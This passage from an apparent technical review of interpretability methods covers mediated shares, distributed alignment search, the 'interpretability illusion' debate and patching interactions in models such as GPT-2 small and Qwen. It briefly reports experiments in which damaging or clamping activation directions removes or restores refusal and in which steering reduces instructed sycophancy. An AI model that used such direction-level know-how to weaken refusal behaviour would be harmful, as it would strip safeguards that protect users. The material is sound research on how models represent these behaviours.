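Restoring the coordinate recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal, with a 95% interval of 90.7% to 97.6%. Restoring the complete state had to recover 100%, as clamping a whole layer always does. The coordinate's high share is less surprising because the researchers chose the connections for their effect on that coordinate and damaged them by projecting out the same direction. The experiment shows that the loss of refusal came mainly from damage to the coordinate. A harmless prompt could also change refusal through other parts of the state, and Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu don't claim that natural refusal is one-dimensional.

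Their sycophancy experiment is closer to a natural contrast. Each of 64 questions came with an instruction either to be sycophantic or not to be. The outcome is the average log-probability per token of a stored sycophantic answer minus that of a stored normal answer, so the model didn't generate any text. In the run with the sycophantic instruction, they replaced parts of the layer 20 state at the answer's token positions with values from the other run. They computed the direction from average activations over responses. The intermediate scores below follow from the shares they report.

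| Part replaced | Score afterwards | Share of the instruction's effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.251 | 0% |
| Coordinate | 0.133 | 29.7% |
| Remainder | 0.058 | 48.5% |
| Complete state | −0.070 | 80.8% |
| Non-sycophantic instruction, no clamp | −0.146 | 100% |

Replacing the coordinate removed 29.7% of the effect when the remainder kept its sycophantic value. Replacing the remainder alone removed 48.5%, and replacing the complete state removed 80.8%, so the coordinate removed a further 32.3 percentage points once the remainder had been replaced. This is close to 29.7%, so the coordinate and the remainder interacted little on average. Replacing the complete state removed less than 100% of the effect, probably because the clamp left the instruction's own tokens unchanged and later layers could still use them.

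One direction in a space of several thousand dimensions thus carried more than a third of what passed through the whole layer 20 state, so it is a real but partial mediator. In a separate test with generated text, steering along the same direction lowered the average sycophancy score given by an AI judge from 80.2 to 38.7. The steering result alone could suggest that the direction accounts for most of the behaviour.

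### A share that changes with the pairs

*Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) found that the mediated share could change substantially with the choice of donor prompts. Each prompt gave Qwen3.6-27B a table that matched four languages to symbols, followed by a short passage in one of those languages. The model had to give the symbol for the passage's language. Mazaheri patched the residual stream near the end of the prompt with activations from a donor prompt whose passage was in another language. If the patch carried the language, the model should look up the donor's language in the recipient's table.

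Mazaheri removed the direction for the donor's language from the patch before inserting the patch, then measured how much less often the model gave the symbol for that language. Mazaheri calculated the direction from the model's weights and each layer's average effect on the final layer, without searching for the direction with the largest effect. Mazaheri repeated the test with three random assignments of donors to recipients.

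| Layer | Fall in answers matching the donor's language (range over pairings) | Mediated share in each pairing |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 11.3 to 19.3 percentage points | 46%, 33%, 44% |
| 42 | 8.0 to 14.7 percentage points | 37%, 27%, 19% |

The share at layer 42 varied by a factor of two, even though the model, layers and direction were the same each time. The numerator and denominator both depend on the pairing, so the share varies more than one would expect from either alone. Mazaheri therefore always reports the share as a range.

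Projecting the direction out of the patch sets the coordinate along it to zero. Mazaheri also tried setting that coordinate to the recipient's value while keeping the rest of the donor's patch. The rate fell by 13.8 points at layer 39 and 8.7 at layer 42, similar to the drops with projection. At least half of the patch's effect remained after projection, so other parts of the state must carry some of the language information.

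A plain random edit removes a shorter vector than the real one, so Mazaheri scaled it up until the lengths matched. At layer 39, this changed the rate by −0.7 to 1.3 points. Removing the directions for other languages had an average effect near zero, and the most damaging one lowered the rate by only 1.4 to 4.2 points. The result is therefore specific to the donor's language and doesn't come merely from removing a large vector.

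### Why small total effects make the share unstable

A mediated share is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so an error in the total matters more when the total is small. For example, if the total effect is 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05, raising or lowering the total by one standard error changes a share of 40% to 36% or 44%. If the total is 0.08 and the indirect effect is 0.032, the share is again 40%, but the same error changes it to 25% or 107%. If the total could plausibly be zero, the share could be any size and either sign.

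Small changes to a prompt can produce this problem. On questions about states, Shih and colleagues found an authority gap of 0.492, which fell to 0.065 when they added redundant statements to the prompt. An indirect effect of 0.02 would be 4% of the larger gap and 31% of the smaller one.

Averaging the shares of individual pairs is especially risky. Suppose one pair has an indirect effect of 2 and a total effect of 4, and another has an indirect effect of 0.5 and a total effect of 0.1. Their shares are 50% and 500%, which average 275%. Dividing the summed indirect effects by the summed total effects gives 2.5/4.1, or 61%. This pooled share is more stable, but it still fails if positive and negative total effects cancel.

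The raw effects should come first, in units such as logits or percentage points, along with the scores from all four runs, so that readers can tell whether a change in the share came from the mediator or from the total effect. Mazaheri gives an absolute difference beside every ratio and does not calculate a ratio when the denominator is near zero.

Each effect also needs an interval that reflects variation between prompt pairs. A *bootstrap* draws pairs at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If a share is reported, both its numerator and its denominator should be recalculated in each draw. Related pairs, such as ten questions about grass, should stay together so that they don't count as independent pieces of evidence. Shih and colleagues similarly resampled whole subjects in their comparison of tasks.

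If every bootstrap draw keeps the same pairings, the bootstrap doesn't measure how much the results vary with the choice of donors. Mazaheri tested 42 components with four different pairings on a second task, tracking objects as they were swapped. Each pairing gave between 15 and 23 statistically significant components, but only 14 were significant in all four. Repeating the experiment with new donors reveals this variation.

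Researchers should report the results of clamping each way separately, because an average share of 34% could come from 34% each way or from 68% one way and 0% the other. They should also test matched random directions with the same swaps at the same layers and positions, and report the strongest control result as well as the average. If they search for the direction with the largest effect, they need to apply the same search to the controls.

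## When a learned direction only appears to mediate

The directions for authority, refusal and sycophancy came from average activations, so researchers had fixed each one before testing whether it changed the answer. Researchers can instead train a direction until swapping its coordinate produces the answer they expect. Training can succeed even at a site that carries almost none of the difference between the prompts, and researchers disagree about what this means.

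### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), the standard way to train a direction. DAS starts from a hypothesis about a variable the model computes. For the indirect-object task, the variable could be whether the indirect object is the first or second name. The correct completion is "Mary" for both "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". But if the model finds the answer by position, replacing the first prompt's position value with the second's should make the model answer "John", the second name in the first prompt.

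The search has four steps:

1. Choose a site in the model and a random unit vector u.
2. Swap the coordinate on u between paired runs, and calculate a loss, usually the negative log-probability of the answer that the hypothesis predicts.
3. Adjust u by gradient descent to lower the loss, without changing the model's weights. Repeat over many pairs.
4. Test u on new pairs. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer.

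DAS can find a subspace instead of one direction by learning a rotation of the whole activation and swapping several of the rotated coordinates. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that training also sets the number of coordinates.

Passing the test is weaker evidence of mediation for a learned direction than for one fixed beforehand, because training searches a huge number of directions for one that passes. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda replaced the weights of an MLP in GPT-2 small with random matrices and still found a direction in it that shifted the model's answers. The effect was even stronger than in the original MLP, although random weights can't have learned anything about the positions of names.

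A direction that passes may also represent something other than the hypothesised variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* describes a subspace that perfectly matched a variable for entailment between words but could be broken down further into representations of the words' identities.

### How two ineffective directions combine

Suppose an activation has two dimensions, *a* and *b*. The value of *a* is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the contrast prompt, but no later component uses it. Later layers add 3*b* to the logit difference, but *b* is 0 on both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call a dimension like *a* "disconnected" and one like *b* "dormant".

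The direction halfway between them is u = (1, 1)/√2. The state's coordinate along u is 1/√2 in the clean run and −1/√2 in the contrast run, a difference of √2. Swapping the clean coordinate into the contrast run therefore adds √2 × u = (1, 1) to the state.

| Clean value swapped into the contrast run | State (a, b) | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| a alone | (1, 0) | 0 |
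| b alone | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate on (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +3 |
| Coordinate on (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |

The mixture varies because of a and influences the output because of b, so it passes a test that either dimension alone would fail. If u makes an angle φ with a, the swap moves b by 2 × cos φ × sin φ, which is largest at 45°. Training that rewards a larger effect will therefore tend towards an equal mixture of a and b.

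MLPs have many dimensions that could contribute to such mixtures. The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but its output has only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later.

### The layer 8 MLP in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect at the final word of the indirect-object prompts. They trained one direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream after layer 8. Both sites lie between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position signal, and the name movers, which use it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the layer 8 MLP.

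The pairs differed only in the order of the two names. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so a figure above 100% means that, on average, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit. The read part of an MLP direction is what remains after removing the component that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero.

| Swap | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
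|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The trained MLP direction behaves like the mixture of a and b. Its effect is substantial, but most of it disappears without the unread part. Swapping the whole MLP helps the model a little in giving the right answer. Subspaces of 100 dimensions gave a similar result.

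The stream direction keeps nearly all its effect. "Read" has a looser meaning there because the later attention heads together read the entire stream, so Makelov and colleagues used the 192 dimensions that the three name movers' queries depend on. They also calculated, without training, the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The calculated direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the trained stream direction, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and swapping along the calculated direction lowered the logit difference by 111.5%. This agreement between a trained direction and one derived from the circuit is good evidence that the stream direction carries the position signal.

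Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Intervening along a trained direction in an MLP's activations could change where the model placed the Eiffel Tower. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights ignore, or when they swapped the whole MLP activation. They also showed that a ROME edit to an MLP's weights is close to an intervention along one direction. When they removed the ignored part of that direction, the intervention achieved less than 0.1% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing works in layers where causal tracing finds little sign of the fact.

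### The objection to calling it an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that inputs can make activations vary along dimensions that later layers ignore. A good direction can therefore have a large component along those dimensions, and an effect that depends on this component is a fact about the network's geometry.

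Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' paper. It turns an input x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second dimension plus the third, which equals x. If the input is 1 and we replace the state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from a run on 5, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 5. Makelov and colleagues regard this direction as illusory and (0, 0, 1) as the real one. Wu and colleagues point out that (0, 0, 1) also has a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8). When they kept only the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), the change in the output fell from 4 to 0.8, so the test would classify the real direction as illusory too.

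This calculation is flawed because a coordinate swap requires a unit vector, and the read part has a length of only 0.45. At unit length, the read part produces the full change of 4. Even with this correction, the test still fails in this network. The output depends on a single direction, so every direction with any effect has the same read part, and the illusory direction passes too. The test can only distinguish illusory directions from real mediators where later layers read many dimensions, as they do in GPT-2.

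Wu and colleagues also question the basis for calling one pathway real. One can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two different ways, and linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of axes. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, where rotating the axes swaps the roles of the two directions. They think GPT-2 is different because a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

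The reply's other objections concern the experiments:

- The trained MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues consider a failure to find anything. Their own earlier work on another model reached about 85%.
- A percentage fall in logit difference can be large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the fall is about 50%.
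- In the factual experiments, each direction was trained and tested on one pair of facts, so it could simply learn to return the other prompt's answer.

The last objection is strong, because those directions were not tested on new facts. The second matters less here, because a 46.7% fall is about 1.6 points of logit difference, and three such contributions would change the answer. Whether the first matters depends on what one wants to measure, since a component can contribute to an answer without being able to change it alone.

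Wu and colleagues repeated the search and got nearly the same accuracies, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the stream. Both sides therefore agree that the layer 8 MLP carries little of the position signal, but they disagree about what an effect along the trained MLP direction shows.

The definitions of direct and indirect effects don't settle whether a learned direction mediates or only appears to. In the example with a and b, the coordinate on (1, 1)/√2 has an indirect effect of +3, and the remainder has an effect of −3 that cancels it. Both values are correct for that choice of mediator. Wu and colleagues would count well-supported cases as evidence of "latent causal structure". Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that this would require almost every MLP between two communicating components to contain a pair of pathways that exactly cancel, which they find implausible.

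Caution is more important when the claim is about ordinary processing. Only the inserted coordinate stays within the variation that inputs produce, although Wu and colleagues say this of the swaps as a whole. No input gives the toy network the state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out more generally in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that a dormant direction doesn't vary across inputs, so moving it necessarily creates an unnatural state.

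### How the training objective inflates an effect

The stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole stream, 140.7% compared with 123.6%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains how a part can have a larger effect than the whole and shows that the excess comes largely from the training objective.

Let Δ be the difference between the two states at a site, and let w be the gradient of the log-odds there, which gives the change in log-odds per unit of movement in each dimension. For small changes, swapping along a unit vector d has the effect

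(w·d) × (d·Δ).

The effects of swapping the state along each direction in a complete perpendicular set add up to w·Δ, the effect of swapping the whole state. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole state only if the remaining directions have a negative combined effect.

For example, let Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Swapping the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along either Δ or w. Swapping along the direction halfway between them has an effect of 1.21, and swapping along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. If w is instead (0, 1), swapping the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 0.5, which is the subspace illusion again.

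When all pairs share one readout direction, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to the whole state, is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the average change in the state and the gradient. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° just before the output. The formula then gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the effect of the whole state.

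The usual DAS loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, so training keeps increasing the direction's effect even after it exceeds the effect of swapping the whole state. To test this explanation, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss. They trained directions on the final state at the last token, where swapping the whole state gives exactly the total effect. The experiment covered 1,168 combinations of task and model, using 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

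With cross-entropy, the trained direction's effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 combinations, and each model's median was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect. Retraining from the same initial directions with a loss that penalised the squared distance from the total effect produced effects a median of 3.0% away from it. The network and data were the same both times, so the difference must come from the loss.

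They then mapped six smaller models at 18,221 sites that the prompt change reaches. Directions trained with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than the whole state at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, the trained direction had an effect although the whole state had no significant positive effect, even when combined with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the total effect.

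Inside the network, the loss should target the whole-state effect at the same site. Training towards that target produced effects close to it, while training towards the total effect still produced effects that were too large, because most sites carry only part of the difference between the prompts.

### The role of attention weights

Much of the excess inside the network comes from changes in attention. One of Tanyel and Ayvaz's prompts was "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and they compared "terrible" with "great" as the outcome. In layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole state at "cherished" produced 9% of the total effect, while swapping only the trained direction produced 86%. When they froze the later attention weights, the trained direction's effect also fell to 9%.

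By layer 10, the last token attends little to "cherished", so changing the state there has little effect on the answer. The natural change in that state may barely affect the key that later heads compare with their queries. A trained direction can combine the natural change with the direction that raises the attention score, just as u combined a with b, and the head then draws much more from that word.

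Across all sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the summed excess but only 10% of the summed whole-state effect. It removed none of the excess at the final state, because no attention layer follows that state.

CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, scores methods by how far their swaps move the log-odds, and DAS has a median score two to three times that of swapping the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that nearly all of this lead came from DAS exceeding the effect of a whole-state swap at the sites where DAS scored best. A higher score therefore doesn't show that DAS located the variable more accurately.

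### Nonlinear maps can fit almost any algorithm

DAS can exaggerate effects even though it only rotates the activation. Some researchers want more flexible maps because models may encode some concepts nonlinearly. With such a map, the researcher converts the activation into another vector, swaps some of that vector's entries, and applies the inverse map to turn the result back into an activation.

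*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the map's complexity, almost any network can be aligned with any algorithm for the task it solves. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for each possible answer, every layer has a state that leads to it. Because the activation then identifies the input, a flexible enough map can act as a lookup table from activations to values of the algorithm's variable. After the swap, the inverse map only has to return a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

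They tested this on the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The hypothesised variable was whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained.

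The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the required map from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, and Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting. Alignment also failed for one of three algorithms in a small network that compared pairs of inputs, where accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the map having too little capacity. But the successful maps scored well on held-out data, so the problem also occurs in practice.

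High accuracy with a nonlinear map is therefore weak evidence without an argument for why the model would encode the variable that way. Restricting the map to rotations also assumes something about the encoding, but a random model can then fail the test.

### Tests for a trained direction

The whole-state swap is the most widely applicable comparison because it involves no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend swapping the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the sentence in the same layer, since an effect may depend on both parts. If the trained direction has a larger effect than these swaps, or is the only one with an effect, the difference isn't evidence that the model uses the site. The comparison can miss information spread over three or more parts of a sentence.

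A ratio near 1 doesn't prove that the direction is right, since two different directions matched the whole state exactly in the example with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The stream direction for name position shows that a ratio above 1 doesn't prove the direction is wrong either.

Splitting the direction into read and unread parts gives more specific evidence about an MLP. The test swaps activations along only the read part, rescaled to unit length. If the effect remains, it doesn't depend on variation in the unread dimensions. If the effect mostly disappears, and swapping the whole MLP activation also has little effect, the direction fits the pattern of the subspace illusion. In the residual stream, this test requires already knowing which heads use the information.

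Freezing attention shows how the direction acts, but the result should be compared with the effect of the whole state under the same freeze, because freezing would also hide the genuine position signal in the indirect-object task. An effect that survives the freeze does not settle whether the direction mediates, either. With another template in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a trained direction produced 49% of the total effect at a site where the whole state produced almost none, and freezing attention removed only 12% of the direction's effect.

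Held-out prompts should have new names, objects and sentence templates so that they can expose a direction that overfits its training pairs, but they don't expose the other problems. Makelov and colleagues tested their MLP direction on such prompts and still found the illusion. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the effects of directions trained with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect on held-out indirect-object templates in all 13 cases with two names. Repeating the search on a copy of the model with random weights is also a useful control, especially for nonlinear maps, because any success there comes from the search.

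## Why the measured share depends on the rest of the model

Even a mediator that didn't have to be searched for, such as a single attention head, has no fixed share of an effect. For one head in the indirect-object circuit, denoising gives an effect almost nine times as large as noising does. The difference between the two effects is called the interaction, and its sign and size depend on what the other components are doing.

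### Either route or both routes

Suppose changing the prompt raises the logit difference from 0 to 4 through two routes in the model. The table shows the effect of clamping only the first route.

| Circuit | Score in denoising run | Score in noising run | Effect by denoising | Effect by noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either route suffices | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Both routes are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 |
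| Each route adds 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda call the first an OR circuit and the second an AND circuit. Noising alone would miss both routes of an OR circuit, and denoising alone would miss both routes of an AND circuit. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to larger circuits built from OR, AND and additive parts. Noising fully recovers the AND and additive parts but not the OR parts, while denoising fully recovers the OR and additive parts but not the AND parts.

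The smallest circuit for a task therefore depends on the test it has to pass, so two researchers using different tests could publish different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake. A circuit that only has to preserve the behaviour needs both routes of every AND part but just one route of every OR part. If removing the circuit must leave the rest of the model unable to do the task, the circuit needs both routes of every OR part but just one route of every AND part.

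### Causes that a counterfactual test misses

Noising applies David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without it. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has adopted this theory along with its known problems. One is *overdetermination*, where several causes are each enough to produce the same effect, as in the OR circuit. A related problem is *preemption*, where one cause produces the effect and a second would have done so if the first had failed. In both cases, removing a real cause changes little or nothing. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary, so a noising effect of zero doesn't show that a component has no causal role.

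Dependence also isn't always transitive. Mueller retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. Ducking depends on the boulder, and survival depends on ducking, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the total effect of the boulder is 1 − 1 = 0. Noising the mediator means keeping the boulder but preventing the duck, which kills the hiker, so the total indirect effect is 1 − 0 = 1. The mediated share is then 1 divided by 0, which is undefined.

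An early component in a language model can likewise control a later one that affects the answer, yet have no net effect on the answer. Mueller found a case in Pythia-70M, a small open model that continues numbered lists. An earlier study had traced this behaviour partly to a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item in a sequence. The published circuit showed no inputs to this feature because the method kept only features that affected the final answer.

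Mueller repeated the analysis with the layer 3 feature's activation as the outcome. The new circuit included features for particular numbers in the first layer, number sequences in the next, and increasing sequences in the one after that. Measuring an intermediate outcome can recover components that an analysis of the answer misses, but it also brings in components of doubtful relevance. Some of the new features responded to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample text more than how the model counts.

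### How large the interaction can be

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved a limit on the interaction. Let z be the residual stream just after the mediator's output joins it in the contrast run, taken over all positions. Changing to the clean prompt moves the mediator's output by a vector d and the rest of the stream by a vector e. If F is the computation from the stream to the score, the four runs give:

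- contrast: F(z)
- denoising: F(z + d)
- noising: F(z + e)
- clean: F(z + d + e)

In this notation,

interaction = [F(z + e + d) − F(z + e)] − [F(z + d) − F(z)].

Both brackets measure the effect of the same step, d, but they start from points that are e apart. The results can differ only if the slope of F in the direction of d changes between the two starting points. Let K be the largest curvature of F in the region that the four runs span, meaning its largest second derivative in any direction. Moving by e can change the effect of a small part of the step d by at most K times the length of that part times the length of e. Adding up the parts gives

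|interaction| ≤ (length of d) × (length of e) × K.

For example, the AND circuit has the score 4mb, where m and b go from 0 to 1. Its curvature is 4 and both moves have length 1, so the limit is 4, which equals the circuit's interaction. If m moved only halfway, the interaction would be 2. Vaidvanathan and colleagues moved six heads in GPT-2 small gradually from one value to the other and found that the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

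The interaction is zero if the mediator or the bypass doesn't move, or if F is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of the stream's entries). Close prompts also help, because halving both moves cuts the limit on the interaction to a quarter but reduces the indirect effects only by about half. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the interaction can be small even when the moves are large, if F happens to be flat in the directions concerned. K is also hard to calculate for a real model, so the result is more useful for explaining when interactions arise than for predicting their size.

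Some benchmarks for interpretability methods use Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured very small interactions in such models, so a method can score well on these benchmarks without having to handle large interactions. They attribute the small interactions to compiled models being piecewise affine, meaning affine within each of many regions. That explanation works only if all four runs fall in the same region. The function 4 × max(m, b) is also piecewise affine, but it is an OR circuit with an interaction of −4.

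### When the two rankings disagree

Researchers often use patching to rank components and then study the highest-ranked ones. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored attention heads in three small models by denoising and by noising, and compared the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
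|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Singular or plural subject | 0.989 |
| Indirect object | Names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | Profession or gendered word | 0.826 |
| Greater-than | Starting year changed to end in 01 | 0.517 |
| Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |

They conclude that the rankings agree when the two prompts are similar. This fits the bound, but similar wording is a poor guide to how far the activations move. The greater-than prompts differ only in the last two digits of one year, about as small an edit as making a singular noun plural, yet the correlation is nearly the lowest in the table. It's safer to measure the interaction than to estimate it from the prompts' wording.

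A low correlation can also exaggerate the disagreement, because most heads have almost no effect and their order means little. On the indirect-object task with unrelated names, the noising scores at ranks 26 and 128 differ by only 0.08 in logit difference. But some of the most important heads also change rank. The table gives average effects over 1,000 pairs of prompts, with ranks out of 144 heads.

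| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

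Head 9.9 copies the correct name to the output. Patching its clean output into a run on a sentence about Alice, Bob and Charlie (denoising) raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John" by 2.575 points. Replacing its output in the clean run with the value from the other sentence (noising) lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, since other heads can also supply the name and some respond when head 9.9's contribution is removed. The interaction is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, or −2.281. If the total effect is about 3.6 points, as estimated for this contrast in the first section, the head's share is about 72% by denoising and 8% by noising.

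Head 9.6, a name mover, looks even worse. Noising it raises the logit difference by 0.473, so a researcher who used only noising would rank it among the three most harmful heads in the model.

Denoising is the misleading test for head 8.6, which works by redirecting the name movers. The contrast sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so redirecting the name movers there can hardly affect the difference between those two logits. Head 5.5, which helps detect the repetition, fails the denoising test for much the same reason. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising.

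### Why removing more heads can do less damage

The effect of clamping several components together also includes interactions among them. For two groups of heads, A and B, with outputs replaced by contrast values in the clean run,

effect of removing both = effect of removing A + effect of removing B + cross-interaction.

The *cross-interaction* is the amount by which removing A changes the effect of removing B, and it is the same if A and B are swapped. Vaidvanathan and colleagues used it to explain why removing all 144 heads from GPT-2 small reduced the logit difference by 3.68 on average, while removing only the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit reduced it by 4.75. Removing all the heads reduced it less on 860 of the 1,000 pairs.

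Removing only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44, and the cross-interaction between the two groups was −2.52. The sum is 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52 = 3.67, which matches the measured 3.68 apart from rounding. While the circuit is intact, the other heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, they lower it by 1.08, towards the wrong name, so removing them as well reverses part of the drop.

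By the theorem, the effect of removing any set of components is the sum of their separate noising effects plus one cross-interaction for every subset of two or more. A set of 26 heads has more than 67 million such subsets, including 325 pairs. The separate noising effects of the 26 circuit heads add up to about 5.7, but removing the heads together has an effect of 4.75. Scores for individual heads can't predict this difference because they don't include the cross-interactions.

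The sign of a cross-interaction is easy to get wrong. In the OR circuit, removing either route has no effect and removing both causes a 4-point drop, so the cross-interaction is +4, although each route's interaction with its bypass is −4. In the AND circuit, removing either route causes a 4-point drop and removing both causes the same 4-point drop, so the cross-interaction is −4.

Both positive and negative cross-interactions occur among the early MLPs that GPT-2 small uses for the greater-than task. Hanna and colleagues had described these MLPs largely as a chain in which each depends on the ones before it. A chain should produce negative cross-interactions, as an AND circuit does, and the first MLP has one with each of the next three. But MLPs 1 and 2 have a positive cross-interaction. Removing MLP 1 lowers the score by 0.374 and removing MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, while removing both lowers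 it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This excess indicates that the two MLPs partly duplicate each other's work, which removing one at a time could not reveal.

The AND and OR labels fail when one of the components is harmful. All 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier duplicate-token, induction or previous-token head have a negative cross-interaction, as expected if the S-inhibition head depends on the earlier one. All eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover have a positive cross-interaction, although the two kinds of head don't duplicate each other. The negative name movers do less harm when the S-inhibition signal is missing. Without head 8.6, for example, the noising effect of head 10.7 shrinks from −1.25 to −0.62. Head 10.7's interaction with the model as a whole has the same sign as that of most heads that detect repetition,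 so that sign can't be used to distinguish the two relationships.

### Averages can hide an interaction

Suppose a model uses an OR circuit on half the prompt pairs and an AND circuit on the other half. The average effect is 2 by both denoising and noising, and the average interaction is 0. A circuit in which each route adds 2 would give the same averages, even though none of the pairs behaves that way.

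Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, found a similar cancellation in Qwen3-32B. They used 601 pairs, each made up of a multiple-choice question and a rewrite meant to keep its meaning. The mediator was the state of the last token as it entered a late stretch of the model, and the outcome was the logit of the correct answer minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer on the original question. For each pair, they ran the model four times, combining each version of the question with each version of the state.

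The interaction between the state and the rest of the prompt averaged only 0.022 (95% interval −0.003 to 0.048) because positive interactions on some pairs cancelled negative ones on others. Its average size, ignoring sign, was 0.202, compared with 0.540 for the effect of exchanging the state. The near-zero average therefore does not show that the state and the rest of the prompt act independently.

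Random errors tend to cancel in an ordinary average, but they inflate an average size because sizes can't be negative. Hu and colleagues ran the model in a low-precision number format, so rounding may account for some of the 0.202. Clamping the state to the value it already has and repeating the calculation under slightly different numerical settings would help estimate how much. Hu and colleagues warn against reading these figures as mediated shares, partly because one token's state leaves out much of what the later layers use.

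Effects also vary widely across pairs in Vaidvanathan and colleagues' results, where the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit. With 1,000 pairs, the averages are still precise, but they are a poor guide to what a head does on any particular prompt. Plotting the interaction for every pair, or at least reporting its standard deviation, would show whether an average near zero comes from many small values or from large ones that cancel.

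### One clamp with opposite effects

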